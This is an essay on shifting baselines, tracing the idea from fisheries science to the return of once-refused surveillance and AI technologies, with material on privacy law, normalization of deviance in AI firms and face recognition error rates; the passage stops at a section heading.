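# Shifting baselines and the step-by-step acceptance of once-rejected AI capabilities

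## What a shifting baseline is and how a refused technology can return

A shifting baseline is a change in the condition people treat as normal, so that they judge each new change against a recent state rather than the original one. The term comes from fisheries science, and conservation researchers have applied it to forests, birds, water and the climate. Writers on privacy have borrowed it to explain a pattern in technology. For example, a city council bans its police from using face recognition, or a company shelves a product after an outcry. Some years later the capability comes back, often in a smaller form, and fewer people object.

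Objections to a technology may fade for three reasons. People may have changed their minds because the technology improved or the harms they feared never arrived. They may have lost sight of where they started, so that a step that once looked large now looks small compared with last year's arrangements. Or they may still dislike the technology as much as ever but have stopped saying so. *Black Mirror?* (2026), a study of public comments on wearable AI devices that record their owners' lives, found this kind of resignation in remarks such as "we gave up privacy years ago". Only the second case is a shifting baseline in the proper sense, but all three look much the same from the outside because the complaints die down in each.

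### Pauly's fisheries scientists

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly published a one-page essay about an error in his own field. His colleagues knew that fish stocks were falling but underestimated the decline. As Soga and Gaston recount in *Shifting baseline syndrome* (2018), each generation of scientists treated the species and stock sizes at the start of their careers as the unaffected condition and measured later change from there, even though stocks had already fallen since the previous generation began.

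Suppose a fish stock shrinks by a fifth during each scientist's career. After four successive careers, about 41 per cent of the original stock is left (0.8⁴), yet each scientist has seen the stock fall by only a fifth since they started and can honestly report a moderate decline.

People noticed the effect before it had a name. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) cites H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries superintendent who in 1903 examined fishers' answers on whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling off. Opinion changed gradually and evenly from the younger fishers to the older. Pauly never thought the effect was limited to fish. In a later article for The Solutions Journal, he wrote that every generation starts by assessing "the world and society" around it and uses what it finds as the baseline for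 everything afterwards.

### Two kinds of forgetting and the test for them

Researchers distinguish two forms of the effect. In generational amnesia, newcomers never knew the earlier state. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change no longer remember it accurately.

To show either kind of shifting baseline, a researcher needs evidence of a real change in the world and of a matching change in what people think is normal. Papworth and colleagues set out this test in 2009. Evidence of the real change is needed because an older person's memory of plentiful fish may be wrong, and evidence about people is needed because a documented decline doesn't show that their standards have changed. In a Yorkshire village, Papworth's group found that younger residents were less aware than older ones of changes in common bird species over twenty years.

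Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) ran a larger version of the test in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*. They asked 330 people how ten British bird species had fared over the long run and compared the answers with long-term monitoring data. Older people's answers agreed better with the data, and older people were also more likely to see a need for conservation action for three declining species. The second result is more interesting here because it connects what people know about the past to what they think should be done.

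The effect seems to be common. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies containing 77 measures of perception. Of the 64 measures that pointed clearly in one direction, 55 showed that older people had a higher baseline than younger people. Some gaps are large. In the upper Gulf of California, where fishery resources fell by at least 60 per cent in fifty years, younger fishers named about a quarter as many depleted species and fishing sites as older ones.

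Younger and older people do not always perceive environmental change differently. da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, asked residents of two Brazilian communities whether ten medicinal trees and shrubs had become more or less available since their childhood or first contact with the plants. They expected a wide gap between young and old near the more degraded forest, but perceptions were fairly similar across age groups.

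The review has limits that matter when applying the idea to other fields. Every study in it compared age groups at a single moment, so none can show whether a population's standard is falling over time or generations merely differ. Most lacked detailed records of past conditions. Soga and Gaston also excluded studies that measured only people's support for environmental action, so their result of 55 out of 64 is about what people perceive. There is much less evidence that people who don't notice a loss come to accept it, which is the central question for a returning technology.

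### What carries over to technology

The mechanism applies easily to technology. Schneier on Security's *Online Privacy and Overfishing* (2024), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, gives an example. Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using its generative AI tools, which suggested that it was watching what people did with them. Some observers objected to calling this "spying" because, they argued, everyone expects a cloud provider to monitor its service. Schneier and Raghavan reply that this expectation has shifted, since people once ran standalone software on machines they controlled. The monitoring is a large change if that earlier arrangement is the reference point, meaning the state of affairs against which a person judges whether a new step is acceptable.

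That description depends on taking the desktop computer as the reference point. *A Critical Take on Privacy in a Datafied Society* (2023) starts from the network instead and reaches the opposite description. It argues that the internet in its natural state never had privacy, so "privacy loss" describes losing something nobody had, and it would be more accurate to speak of privacy gained in the few areas where some protection exists. Both accounts get the history roughly right, but they disagree about where to begin, and no measurement will settle that disagreement.

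Fisheries scientists are better placed to recover an earlier baseline than people who study privacy. Alleway and colleagues describe how researchers working on snapper in eastern Australia suspected that their baseline was too recent, so they reconstructed estimates of catches from as much as 60 years before it. Nobody can do the same for how much privacy people had in 1985. But when a technology is refused, the ban, court ruling or company announcement has a date and a text, so it shows what the institution that issued it considered unacceptable at the time. Finding out what the public thought requires surveys from the same period.

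A more serious difference is that almost everyone would call a shrinking fish stock a loss, while a newly accepted technology may be an improvement. A city might turn down a face-matching system because it often misidentifies people, then five years later buy one that seldom does. A resident who objected only the first time hasn't forgotten the earlier standard, because the system itself has improved. Ecologists face a mild form of this problem. Soga and Gaston concede that there is no single correct baseline and that baselines can also shift while conditions improve, and Alleway and colleagues warn against "nostalgic pasts", meaning an imagined pristine state based more on present regret than on history. Calling somebody's baseline "shifted" implies that the earlier one was the right one to keep, which is usually a safe assumption for fish but needs an argument for technology.

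People who borrow the idea from ecology also tend to overlook a difference in timescale. The ecological evidence is mostly about generations, but a refused technology can return within a few years, when most of the adults who objected are still around. Over so short a period, the relevant form would be personal amnesia, and comparisons between age groups are weak evidence about that. Turnover inside an institution might have some of the same effect as generational change, since a police force or a product team can replace most of its members in a decade. Schneier and Raghavan say that members of their own profession treat as normal whatever was commonplace when they started, which is a plausible observation by two insiders but not a measurement.

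A shifted baseline can also make a return harder. Scotland has had no wild wolves or lynx for at least three hundred years. In *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, Whitehead and Hare (2025) suggest that this absence feeds the conflict over bringing them back, because nobody remembers living beside the animals and so both romantic and frightening ideas about them spread unchecked. If they are right, a long and effective ban on a technology could harden opposition to it, because the ban becomes normal and people have no experience to correct their fears.

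### Habituation and function creep

Critics of surveillance often use "shifting baseline" loosely, for any process that leads people to live with more surveillance. The concept is distinct from two related ideas.

Habituation is a weakening of a person's reaction to something through repeated exposure. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), measured it with brain scans and eye tracking while people saw computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell, then partly recovered between one day and the next. In a second, three-week experiment, people installing apps on their own phones heeded the permission warnings less and less, though the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance. A habituated person may still hold the old standard for which permissions an app should have, but no longer pay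 attention to the warnings. The partial recovery suggests habituation, because a person who had adopted a new standard would have no obvious reason to return to the old one overnight.

Function creep is a change in a system itself, whatever people think of it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper work that transforms the system without anyone quite noticing and is therefore open to dispute. More simply, a system or its data spreads to purposes beyond those for which people first accepted it. This happened with TraceTogether, Singapore's contact-tracing programme for COVID-19. In June 2020 the minister overseeing it said that the app and its data were "purely for contact tracing, period" (KASU, *Singapore Says COVID-19 Contact Tracing Data Can Be Requested By Police*, 2021). By January 2021, 78 per cent of people in the country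 were using the app or its companion token. That month the Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*, 2021).

Police made little use of the data, but the purposes it was available for had expanded. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) said in February that police had asked for the data once, after a murder in May 2020, and got nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app.

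These processes can reinforce one another. A system acquires a new purpose, people stop noticing it, and they eventually compare the next proposal with that wider purpose. The steps in such a sequence could be what Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan call "privacy nicks", losses of privacy too small to trigger the law or public alarm. Each step still needs its own evidence, since showing that a database has spread to new uses does not show that anyone's idea of normal has changed.

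### Consent, and why the small steps might matter

The Singapore case also shows why "public consent" is ambiguous. It can mean approval, which researchers measure in surveys, or authorisation, the kind of permission that makes a practice legitimate. Nearly four in five people used TraceTogether, but they did so while ministers were telling them it was only for contact tracing, so their use of it can hardly authorise police access. The police did have legal authority, under a criminal procedure code that the minister said he had not thought about when he gave his assurance, but that authority is not evidence of whether people approved. A practice can have either approval or authorisation without the other, and may gain one while losing the other.

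Some AI researchers worry about this kind of drift on a much larger scale. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues set out the hypothesis of "gradual disempowerment", which holds that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human roles in many small steps, with no sudden takeover. If people judge each replacement only against the one before, they may never decide whether to accept the total change.

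### Three questions for every case

In this report, a refusal is a public decision by a company, legislature, court or regulator not to build, sell or permit a capability. A return is the later introduction of all or part of that capability, by the same body or another. Three questions help distinguish one return from another.

People may accept a technology they once refused because its scope, accuracy or safeguards have changed. If a legislature rejected continuous scanning of crowds and later allowed officers to check one photograph under a warrant, its members may have applied their original standard to a milder proposal. The shifting-baseline explanation is most persuasive when the returned version is about as intrusive as the refused one and no more accurate.

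Different actors may take different steps toward accepting a technology. When a company withdraws a product and a rival sells something similar, no one has necessarily changed position. Sometimes a step is hard to identify. Singapore's police could already obtain the contact-tracing data under an existing power, so they did not need a new law, and the public never had a proposal to object to.

Commentators often infer from a lack of protest that objection to a refused technology has faded. This is weak evidence, since people also stay silent when they think protest is useless or have not heard that the technology has returned. Better evidence would be answers to the same survey question asked before the refusal and after the return, or a count of complaints and lawsuits over the same period. Where nobody took such a measurement, we do not know whether objection faded.

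Even good answers to all three questions leave a problem with how the cases are chosen. A collection of refused technologies that came back can show that such a return is possible and who moved it along, but it cannot show how often refusals fail. For that, someone would have to list every refusal made in a given period, whatever its outcome, and follow each one forward. Soga and Gaston suspect a similar distortion in the fisheries research, where studies that found no difference between age groups may have gone unpublished. Refusals that hold are easy to miss because a product that stays off the market gives reporters little to write about. They would also be some of the most informative cases, especially any in which people kept objecting for years while similar technologies spread around them.

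## The case that objection fades because the point of comparison moves

If people compare each new use of a technology with last year's arrangements, a capability they once refused can return without anyone having persuaded them to accept it. Writers applied this idea to privacy long before the current arguments about AI. In May 2010 a columnist in The Tech (2010), MIT's student newspaper, used Pauly's term to explain why students were more relaxed than their parents about personal information. The columnist described the world the students had grown up in as "virtually privacy-free".

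Schneier and Raghavan's essay on overfishing (also published on Schneier on Security as *How Online Privacy Is Like Fishing*, 2024) extends the idea to the law. American courts ask whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy", so legal protection may shrink as people come to expect less privacy.

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan give the fullest version of that argument in *Privacy Nicks* (2024). They think American privacy law helps people get used to being watched because it deals only with large intrusions.

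### Nicks and chops

They define a "nick" as a use of technology that makes people's information more widely known or used but carries little or no risk of immediate harm. A "chop" carries a significant, immediate and unreasonable risk. Their main example of a chop is Clearview AI, which copied about three billion images from the web and gave police a tool for identifying people by their faces. After the New York Times exposed it in January 2020, Facebook, Google and Twitter demanded that it stop.

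To tell a nick from a chop, Hartzog and colleagues ask how much a deployment lowers the cost of surveillance, how far it breaks with existing norms, how much power it gives the watchers, and how many people it affects. A low score on one criterion can be enough to make it a nick. Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras make it cheap to film a street, have supplied police with footage, and are on very many front doors, so they look like a chop on three criteria. But they seem to break less with existing norms, because they spread over most of a decade among people who already knew security cameras from banks and shops. Ring sold more than 1.4 million devices in 2020, after reports of data breaches and of employees looking at customers' videos.

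This way of sorting makes part of the theory true by definition. If a doorbell camera counts as a nick because it doesn't disturb anyone's norms, then finding that nicks draw little objection tells us nothing new. The theory's substantive claim is that people who have lived with doorbell cameras go on to accept something they would otherwise have refused.

Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by scanning its owner's face, is a better example of that claim. The phone encrypts the scan and stores it locally, so Apple has no central database of faces, and Hartzog and colleagues regard the 2017 launch as barely an intrusion. Their worry is that owners now scan their faces every day and may mind less when somebody else wants to scan them. They see a similar change with smart glasses. Google Glass met a public backlash in 2013, but ten years later headsets and camera glasses from Apple and Meta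 met more excitement than alarm. However, they have no survey to show that attitudes changed, and the products also differed.

### Why judges and lawmakers overlook nicks

Hartzog and colleagues argue that three habits of legal thinking keep small privacy intrusions, which they call "nicks", out of court. One is a focus on harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court required people suing in federal court to show a "concrete harm", even where Congress had created a right to sue without one. A single doorbell camera does no such harm to a passer-by, although a city full of them could record most of that person's day.

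Judges also tend to treat exposure as a waiver of privacy. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads, and in 1988 it ruled similarly on rubbish left at the kerb. Companies rely on the same reasoning when a customer clicks "I agree".

The last habit, which Hartzog and colleagues call proximity, is to consider one person and one act at a time. A judge decides whether a particular disclosure injured a particular plaintiff. Nobody in the case has to ask what happens when thousands of businesses do the same thing, or how one customer's consent helps a company build a system that it then uses on other people. Hartzog and colleagues concede that the law has some reason to neglect these nicks, since perhaps no single one does enough harm to deserve a remedy.

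The test of reasonable expectations makes the problem worse. Under this test, from *Katz v. United States* (1967), a person must have actually expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. If many small intrusions lower what people expect, a practice that failed the test in one decade can pass it in the next without any judge changing the rule. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), for example, the Court held that police conducted a search when they aimed a thermal imager at a house, partly because the device was not "in general public use". Justice Stevens, dissenting, called this criterion "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy grows as such devices become common.

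Judges could avoid this by reading "reasonable" to mean what people are entitled to, regardless of what they predict will happen. Winston Smith in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* knows that the police will probably find his diary, but it is still reasonable for him to want it private. Hartzog and colleagues think American courts rely too little on such principles to stop the slide.

### A slippery slope with a mechanism

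This is a slippery-slope argument, and Hartzog and colleagues accept the label. They use a mechanism from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh to answer the usual objection that nothing is strong enough to push a society all the way to the worst outcome before somebody stops it. Suppose a town buys street cameras under a policy that rules out face recognition. Years later, the software costs almost nothing to add, and opponents must argue against upgrading equipment the town already owns. Yet residents might well have rejected cameras and face recognition if the two had been offered together at the start.

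The mechanism is convincing, but it doesn't require anyone's baseline to move. The residents may think what they always thought about face recognition, with only the price having changed.

Hartzog and colleagues use psychology to explain the change in attitudes. Repeated exposure to a thing tends to make people like it more, and experiments by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe suggest that people judge what is normal partly by how common it is. It is much less certain that this happens with surveillance. Hartzog and colleagues admit that "questions remain about whether this dynamic exists" and that the ideal studies would follow people over time. They argue that lawmakers shouldn't wait for those studies, because normalization may have gone too far by the time the results arrive. A later section covers laboratory experiments on small steps, which test part of the claim.

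### What a moving reference point would predict

A small model makes the claim more exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Let exposure to surveillance rise by *s* units each period. After each rise, people's reference point moves toward the new level and closes a fraction *a* of the gap. People object in any period when the gap, measured just after the rise, is greater than *T*. Each period's gap *g* is whatever was left of the previous one plus the new step:

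*g*(next) = (1 − *a*) × *g* + *s*

The gap stops growing when people adapt in each period by as much as exposure rises. This happens when *a* × *g* = *s*, so the gap settles at *s*/*a*.

With *s* = 2, *a* = 0.25 and *T* = 10, the gap goes 2, 3.5, 4.6, 5.5, 6.1 and approaches 8, so nobody ever objects, even after fifty periods, when total exposure has reached 100. If the reference point never moves (*a* = 0), the gap equals the total exposure and objection starts in the sixth period. A single jump of 12 draws objection immediately.

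| How exposure reaches 12 | Gap in the sixth period | When people object |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps of 2, moving reference point | 6.6 | Never |
| Six steps of 2, fixed reference point | 12 | From the sixth period |
| One jump of 12 in the first period, moving reference point | 2.8 | In the first period only |

In the model, the same total change provokes more objection when it comes quickly. Steps of up to *a* × *T*, here 2.5 per period, can continue forever without objection, while steps of 3 meet objection in the seventh period. The jump in the last row meets objection for one period, so a company that can wait out the initial anger may not face any more.

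Clearview and Ring fit the prediction, but they differ in more than speed. Ring's customers chose to buy their cameras and got something in return, whereas Clearview collected photographs of people who had never heard of it. Slow change also gives people time to see whether any harm follows, so the same pattern would appear if acceptance came from experience. Vividly reminding people how things used to be might separate the two explanations. The reminder should bring back some of the objection if their reference point has moved, but make little difference if they have learned that their fears were misplaced.

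The model raises a problem for the cycle Hartzog and colleagues describe, in which nicks wear down resistance until a company can make a chop unchallenged, and the chop then sets a new floor for further nicks. In the model, steady nicks leave people closer to objecting. A population at rest will tolerate a jump of up to 10. After a long run of steps of 2, it still has a gap of about 6 when the next step arrives, so it objects to anything much above 4. A quiet spell would therefore prepare people for a chop better than more nicks would. For the cycle to work, *T* also has to rise, which means that people react less to a gap of the same size. That would be habituation or resignation, which a moving reference point can't produce alone.

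The model also describes the public as if it were one person. Hartzog and colleagues stress that a harm that is minor for one person can be severe for another, and that communities of color tend to feel the effects first and hardest. Average objection can therefore be low even when one group has never stopped objecting.

### Limits that don't depend on expectations

If expectations drift, any rule that rests on them will drift too, so Hartzog and colleagues want lawmakers to base limits on something else. They want courts to recognise harm to groups as an injury and to replace the expectations test with questions about collective wellbeing and the unjust use of power. They also want rules on the design of the tools, such as California's design code for children, which requires companies to set privacy to a high level by default. They propose outright bans on the most dangerous practices,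 because warrants and consent forms mostly give those doing the surveillance a procedure to complete.

Hartzog and colleagues are less impressed by the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson's attempt to "future-proof" the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids unreasonable searches. Ferguson proposes six principles for judging new surveillance tools, including limits on tracking people and on storing data permanently. Hartzog and colleagues like the principles but object that a technology must still cross some threshold before a court acts. Judges set that threshold, and they use the same phones and apps as everyone else, so their point of comparison may move too.

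Schneier and Raghavan recommend following fisheries managers, who stopped comparing each decade with the last, worked out what a healthy system looks like and turned that into legal limits. This is harder for privacy, because scientists can measure whether a fish stock is replacing what boats take, but no such test exists for privacy and somebody has to choose the limit. Schneier and Raghavan would leave that choice to a "scientifically informed and democratic regulatory process", but the voters in any such process have the same shifted baselines that worry the two writers. An early ban avoids this problem, but it fixes in law the judgement of people who had little experience of the technology.

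### Courts that try to restore the old balance

The main objection to the legal part of this argument is that judges have often done the reverse of what it predicts. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), the law professor Orin Kerr argued that courts adjust the rules on searches to keep the balance of power roughly where it was. In *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment*, a reply to a critic, he explained that courts tighten the restrictions when new technology greatly expands government power and loosen them when it shrinks that power. In the model's terms, the judges' reference point stays fixed while the public's moves.

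Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* reports that Kerr later called this "the Supreme Court's adopted methodology" and pointed to two decisions. *Riley v. California* (2014) required police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone, and *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended protection to the location records that phone companies keep. Hartzog and colleagues reply that such an adjustment is "impossible" under current law, because even the strongest privacy laws leave people more exposed than they were before.

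That reply has been harder to defend since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to hand over location data for every phone it had recorded within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users. Officers narrowed these to nine and then to three, whose names they obtained, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that it had not carried out a search, because the data covered only a short time and Chatrie had chosen to share it with Google.

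The Court rejected both arguments in June 2026. Justice Kagan wrote that Fourth Amendment protection has never started only when an intrusion "goes too far", so even a small intrusion counts, and that people don't waive their privacy by using a phone in the ordinary way. She also used the founding era as the baseline, quoting *Kyllo*'s aim of preserving the privacy that existed "when the Fourth Amendment was adopted".

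The adjustment was slow. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, pointed out that *Chatrie* was the U.S. Supreme Court's first decision on digital surveillance since 2018. Kerr considers delay an important condition for successful adjustment, but on the shifting-baseline view it is dangerous because a practice becomes normal while the courts wait. In this case the public had little chance to get used to the practice because, as the Court noted, most users didn't know about it. Google had in any case moved the data onto users' own devices in July 2025 and said it could no longer answer such warrants.

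The ruling is also narrow. The Court left open whether the warrant was valid, so police may still be able to make such searches with a valid one. And the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, while many of the nicks that Hartzog and colleagues describe come from companies and their customers. Kerr's objection therefore defeats the claim that constitutional protection must fall whenever expectations fall, but it has no bearing on whether expectations have fallen or on private surveillance such as a neighbor's camera.

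### The same drift inside organisations

Standards can slip inside the companies that build a technology as well as in public opinion. Company staff may judge each decision about what to accept against the one before. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. An organisation breaks one of its own safety norms, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions its members regard the breach as normal.

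Vaughan's case was the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol told NASA that the rubber O-ring seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold forecast for the next morning. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had recorded erosion of the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next approval easier. Supporters of a launch had once had to prove that it was safe, but by 1986 the people who wanted a delay had to prove that it was unsafe. Nobody had forgotten the erosion, which was in the files, but people now interpreted it differently.

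Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies face the same conditions. They take four mechanisms from research on organisational failure:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, so the burden of proof shifts to those who urge caution.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
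- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from reaching the people who could act on them, through nothing more sinister than the division of labour.
- Erosion of independent oversight sets in as regulators and the firms they regulate grow used to working together.

The second mechanism is the closest to a shifting baseline. Barkett and colleagues write that each generation of AI systems that companies release without catastrophe raises the level of risk that seems acceptable for the next. They call the inference from past success logically invalid, which is a little too strong. Twenty-four shuttle missions had returned safely before *Challenger*'s last flight, and that record was some evidence of safety. But if every flight carried the same risk, 24 successes could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a failure rate above about 12 per cent. For AI companies, a clean record is even weaker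 evidence about the next model, because each new model differs from the last.

Young industries also lack an older standard to deviate from. NASA had mature procedures, but AI companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests, so current industry practice becomes the baseline. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, when Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the federal regulator nominally oversaw.

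None of this shows that the process is under way in AI companies, and Barkett and colleagues say so. They describe their contribution as conceptual and write that "consistency is not proof". Their three historical cases all ended in disaster, so they can show how drift works but not how often it causes damage. When a safety researcher resigns or a company rewrites its safety policy, the cause could be drift or an organisation learning under difficult conditions.

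They propose a test using successive versions of companies' published safety policies. Researchers would code each revision as stricter or looser, then compare its date with the dates of other events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and clarify or strengthen the thresholds. If standards are slipping, revisions should follow competitors' moves, with looser wording and firmer provisions for relaxing a rule when a rival does. The test would be hard to run cleanly because a rival's release of a powerful model is both a competitive event and a source of safety information. The most useful revisions would be those that followed only one of the two, such as a revision made after a serious accident in a month when no competitor released anything.

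## The case that acceptance comes from experience and better safeguards

A company can learn from new evidence that a safety rule was too strict and relax it, and the public can learn in the same way. On this view, an early refusal is a judgement about an immature technology, made when nobody knows how often it will fail or who will misuse it. Refusing at that stage is sensible because a council can lift a ban later but can't undo a wrongful arrest. If the technology then improves, its owners accept limits, and several years of use elsewhere produce little of the harm that people predicted, anyone who still refuses on the original grounds is ignoring evidence. It would therefore be more worrying if the public never changed its mind than if it did.

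### The privacy panic cycle

Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn turned this view into a general theory in *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. They divide the public's reaction to a new technology into four stages. At first, few people have the technology and few worry about it. Privacy advocates then raise the alarm, and journalists and politicians amplify it until fear peaks. Fear subsides as people use the technology and learn what it is good for, and eventually most stop worrying.

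One of Castro and McQuinn's examples is the portable camera. George Eastman began selling the Kodak for $25 in 1888. Earlier cameras required subjects to hold a pose, sometimes for more than a minute, but anyone could photograph a stranger in the street with a Kodak. Empoprise-BI (2015), a blog whose author worked for a seller of face recognition systems, quotes the newspapers they collected. The Hartford Courant warned respectable citizens that photographs of their unguarded moments might be shown to their Sunday school pupils, and the Hawaiian Gazette complained of the merciless "Kodak fiend". Theodore Roosevelt told a boy who tried to photograph him that he ought to be ashamed of himself.

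People got used to cameras, but that doesn't show that their fears were unfounded. *Privacy and the Good Life* (RealClearBooks, 2024) recounts that the same fears led Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis to write their influential Harvard Law Review article on privacy, and that people began to sue over the unauthorised distribution of their pictures. So the public came to accept cameras while the law was starting to punish their misuse. The harm may have stayed small partly because so many people complained about it early.

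Castro wants policymakers to act on clear harm and to be wary of polls that show public concern. Adam Thierer, a sympathetic researcher who spoke at the launch, noted in Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015) that Castro and McQuinn never say what harm would be serious enough to justify alarm. Without such a standard, the theory is hard to refute, because a fear that faded counts as a panic and one that persists can always be placed at an earlier stage of the cycle. That is roughly where Castro and McQuinn put face recognition in 2015. The panel at the launch agreed that government uses of technology deserve more care than commercial ones, according to ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015).

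Technology companies help fund ITIF. ITIF's *Our Supporters*, a recent list rather than the one from 2015, includes Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NEC America, which belongs to the group whose face recognition software UK police use. This funding doesn't make the argument wrong. But Castro and McQuinn chose their own historical cases (photography, the transistor and radio-frequency tags), and a fair test would also need cases in which the fears came true.

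Castro and McQuinn think panics recur "because memories fade", meaning that people forget that earlier fears did not come true. Hartzog and colleagues worry instead that people forget how much privacy they used to have. Both explanations could be right, but about different people.

### Slow adoption as time to correct mistakes

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades because people had to build products, learn to use them and reorganise their work. Their September 2025 guide to the essay, in their newsletter of the same name, adds that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI rather than when developers create it, so society has many points at which to intervene. This would mean that the first decision about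 a refused technology matters less than it seems, because a slow rollout exposes faults while they still affect few people.

The argument applies less well to surveillance than to office software. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that making a tool available is different from getting people to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, for example, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But police cameras affect people who never chose to use them. The police decide how quickly the cameras spread, and passers-by cannot try the technology before it is used on them.

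Slow adoption gives people time to notice harms, but this helps only if somebody is looking for them. Narayanan and Kapoor have also limited what they claim for slow adoption. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* explains that slow adoption is their argument about jobs, while their answer to misuse is resilience, meaning defences spread across society. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call institutions a source of stability but add that they "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose".

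### What the error rates show

Face recognition is a good test of the learning view because one of the main objections to the technology was measurable. A live system compares each passer-by with a watchlist of wanted people. It can fail to recognise someone who is on the list (a false negative) or flag someone who isn't (a false positive, or false alert). The software gives each comparison a similarity score, and the police choose the threshold above which it raises an alert. With a higher threshold, the system produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people, so an accuracy figure means little without the threshold and the size of the watchlist.

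The best-known early evidence of bias in face analysis software is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. In an article republished by the University of Reading in 2026, the psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray recall that it found error rates 40 times higher for darker-skinned women than for white men. The study tested software that guesses a person's gender, not software that recognises who they are. For recognition, Ritchie and Gray cite figures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for 16 leading algorithms, which now miss fewer than 1 per cent of true matches when false positives are held at 0.3 per cent. Their false positive rates for non-white faces are slightly higher but below 0.5 per cent.

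A false positive rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean 300 false alerts for every 100,000 faces. Police can get far fewer by choosing a stricter threshold and a shorter watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested one live system on footage of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff. With a threshold of 55 and a watchlist of 18,000 images, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 people who are not on the list, or about 18 per 100,000. The table gives the number per 100,000 for other settings.

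| Threshold | Wanted people recognised | False alerts per 100,000 faces, watchlist of 18,000 | False alerts per 100,000 faces, watchlist of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 120 | 12 |
| 50 | 92% | 53 | 5 |
| 55 | 89% | 18 | 2 |
| 60 | 87% | 5 | Fewer than 1 |

How far an officer should trust an alert also depends on how many wanted people walk past. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 are on the longer watchlist. At a threshold of 55, the system should recognise 89 of them and wrongly flag about 18 other people, so roughly one alert in six is false. If only ten wanted people walk past, it should recognise about nine and still flag about 18 others, so two alerts in three are false.

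Police report a far lower rate of false matches from live facial recognition on the street than earlier testing found. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, only ten of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were false, or about one for every 330,000 faces scanned (0.0003 per cent). The National Physical Laboratory had earlier tested the force's NEC software at the same threshold and found one false match in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000, Computer Weekly reported. The police figure is about fifty times lower. Different watchlists, newer software or the way officers record alerts might explain some of the gap.

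These figures show how somebody could change their answer without changing their standard. The College of Policing suggests in its guidance that a live system should wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in most situations. At a threshold of 50, the Corsight system would wrongly flag about 1 in 375 Black women with the longer watchlist and about 1 in 3,700 with the shorter one. A resident who wanted the guideline to hold for every group would refuse the system with the longer watchlist and accept it with the shorter one.

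The evidence on bias is less reassuring than the overall rates. At a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups. But only three volunteers set off false alerts at that threshold, even against a list of 180,000 images, and the laboratory says three is too few to reveal a difference. At a threshold of 50, ten volunteers did, and the differences were statistically significant, with a rate of 1.7 per cent for Black volunteers and zero for white ones. Errors have become rare, but most of those in this test affected Black people. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* adds that the laboratory's test data under-represent young people, whom critics say police increasingly stop because of live face recognition.

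### A fault that took years to surface

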